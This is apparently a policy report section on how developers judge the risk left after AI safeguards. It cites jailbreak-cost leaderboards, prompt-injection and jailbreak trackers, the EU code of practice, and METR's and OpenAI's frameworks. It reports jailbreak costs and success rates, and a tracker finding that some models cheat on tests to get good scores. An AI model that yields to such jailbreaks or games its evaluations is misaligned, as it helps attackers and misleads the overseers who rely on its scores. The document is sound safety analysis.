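In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four companies' models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Spending $14,000 would deter a casual user, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

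FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard made up only of defences that other developers already use, so a company that fell short could hardly call it impractical.

Safeguards can also rank differently depending on the danger. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was processing, and attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. On a test of cheating to get a good score, Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%. Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under the sustained pressure a determined attacker would apply.

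An attacker who can't break a well-protected model may have many other models to try. The organization Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Eighty-one models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and two passed. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while those who claimed to be safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time. The results suggest that many public models have weak safeguards, though they don't show that the answers were good enough to cause a catastrophe. Weak safeguards on other models make it easier for a developer to argue that its own release adds little risk.

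Hours, dollars and success rates are hard to compare, and the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks could help. Tom's Hardware explains that the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The forum advises against relying on the draft for now. The scale also measures ability relative to what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak's score could fall because other models had become more dangerous.

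### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties the code covers began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, began a year later.

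METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter. Its safety mitigations include filtering the training data, giving people access in stages, and keeping the model's reasoning readable. Its security mitigations protect unreleased weights through encryption, access limits, and measures against disloyal staff. A model weaker than an open-weight model already on the market is exempt from the security requirement, since a thief could download the better model instead.

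The developer needs adequate mitigations for both deployment and security, so a good classifier doesn't make up for weak security. METR's sample also sets different deadlines for the two. If a model could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, the developer must reach RAND's security level 3 before developing the model. Filters, refusals, monitoring and identity checks for advanced functions must be ready before outsiders can use it.

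The developer must also verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't find a universal jailbreak. None of the systems in the UK institute's report would have met that condition, because the institute's experts broke all of them, some within hours. METR chose these requirements as examples. The code doesn't prescribe them, and METR warns that they may not be sufficient.

The code does require the developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In METR's version, the developer defines tiers of risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached. It compares each model with the tiers and allows a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is too high, it adds mitigations and assesses the risk again. Development, release and use can go ahead only when the developer judges the corresponding risk acceptable.

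OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers safety mitigations in its chapter on assessing and reducing risk, and security in a separate chapter. To decide whether to accept the remaining risk, OpenAI considers how likely and how severe the harm is, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and which tier the model has reached. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless further mitigations sufficiently minimize that risk. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable.

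OpenAI leaves out some of the most useful parts of METR's sample. It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but doesn't say what safeguards or level of security each tier requires. It promises "appropriate safety margins" without saying how large they are. It also doesn't explain how the chance of theft affects the decision, although its definition of systemic risk includes harm from storing a model.

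The tiers also fit poorly with the harm they are meant to prevent. For this policy, OpenAI adopts the lower legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But its upper two tiers for cyber and CBRN closely follow the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designed that framework for far larger disasters, so a model in the lowest tier might help cause a disaster that meets the legal definition. OpenAI could deal with this through its overall judgement of the risk, but the tiers themselves give little warning.

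### Why developers should rate residual risk

Knowing what a dangerous model can do isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release it. If the developer withheld every model that could help an attacker, defenders would lose access too. To estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, the developer has to name the safeguards it is relying on. Outsiders can then attack those specific safeguards, as British testers did with ChatGPT agent.

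Even rough estimates can help a developer choose what to improve. In the invented example, a developer could see from rough figures that turning off the monitoring was a bad idea. Without any estimate, a company might spend most of its money on classifiers because their results are easy to measure, and neglect the security of the weights.

The safeguards also don't have to work forever. The UK AI Security Institute points out that building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so less careful developers will eventually have one too. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay attackers from getting easy access to that ability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the model and society can prepare.

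Gaining time is the best argument for accepting imperfect safeguards, but it is stronger for some dangers than others. A few months might be enough to find and fix many software flaws, but not to prepare for a new kind of biological attack. The buffer may also be short. The institute cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

### Why a favourable rating can still mislead

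Disasters of this size are rare, so experience does little to correct a bad estimate. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 50. There would still be an 82% chance of ten years without one, and the developer would probably take those years as proof that its estimate was right.

Small errors can also compound. A developer might underestimate, by a factor of two each, how many attempts get past its safeguards, what share of those its monitoring misses, and how much harm each missed attempt does. Its estimate of the risk would then be eight times too low, though no single judgement would look unreasonable. Since the same company makes all of these judgements and profits from the release, the errors are likely to all understate the risk.

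Tests of individual safeguards also can't show how often those safeguards will be missing. If the monitoring in the invented example were off for half the year without anyone noticing, the total would rise from 6 to 10, but the published test results would stay the same. A developer should include the chance of such a gap in its estimate.

For biological weapons and stolen weights, a developer might have no clear evidence of a mistake until a catastrophe happens. The developer should therefore require a wide safety margin for those risks before release, and should not treat a lack of known incidents as a reason to reduce it.
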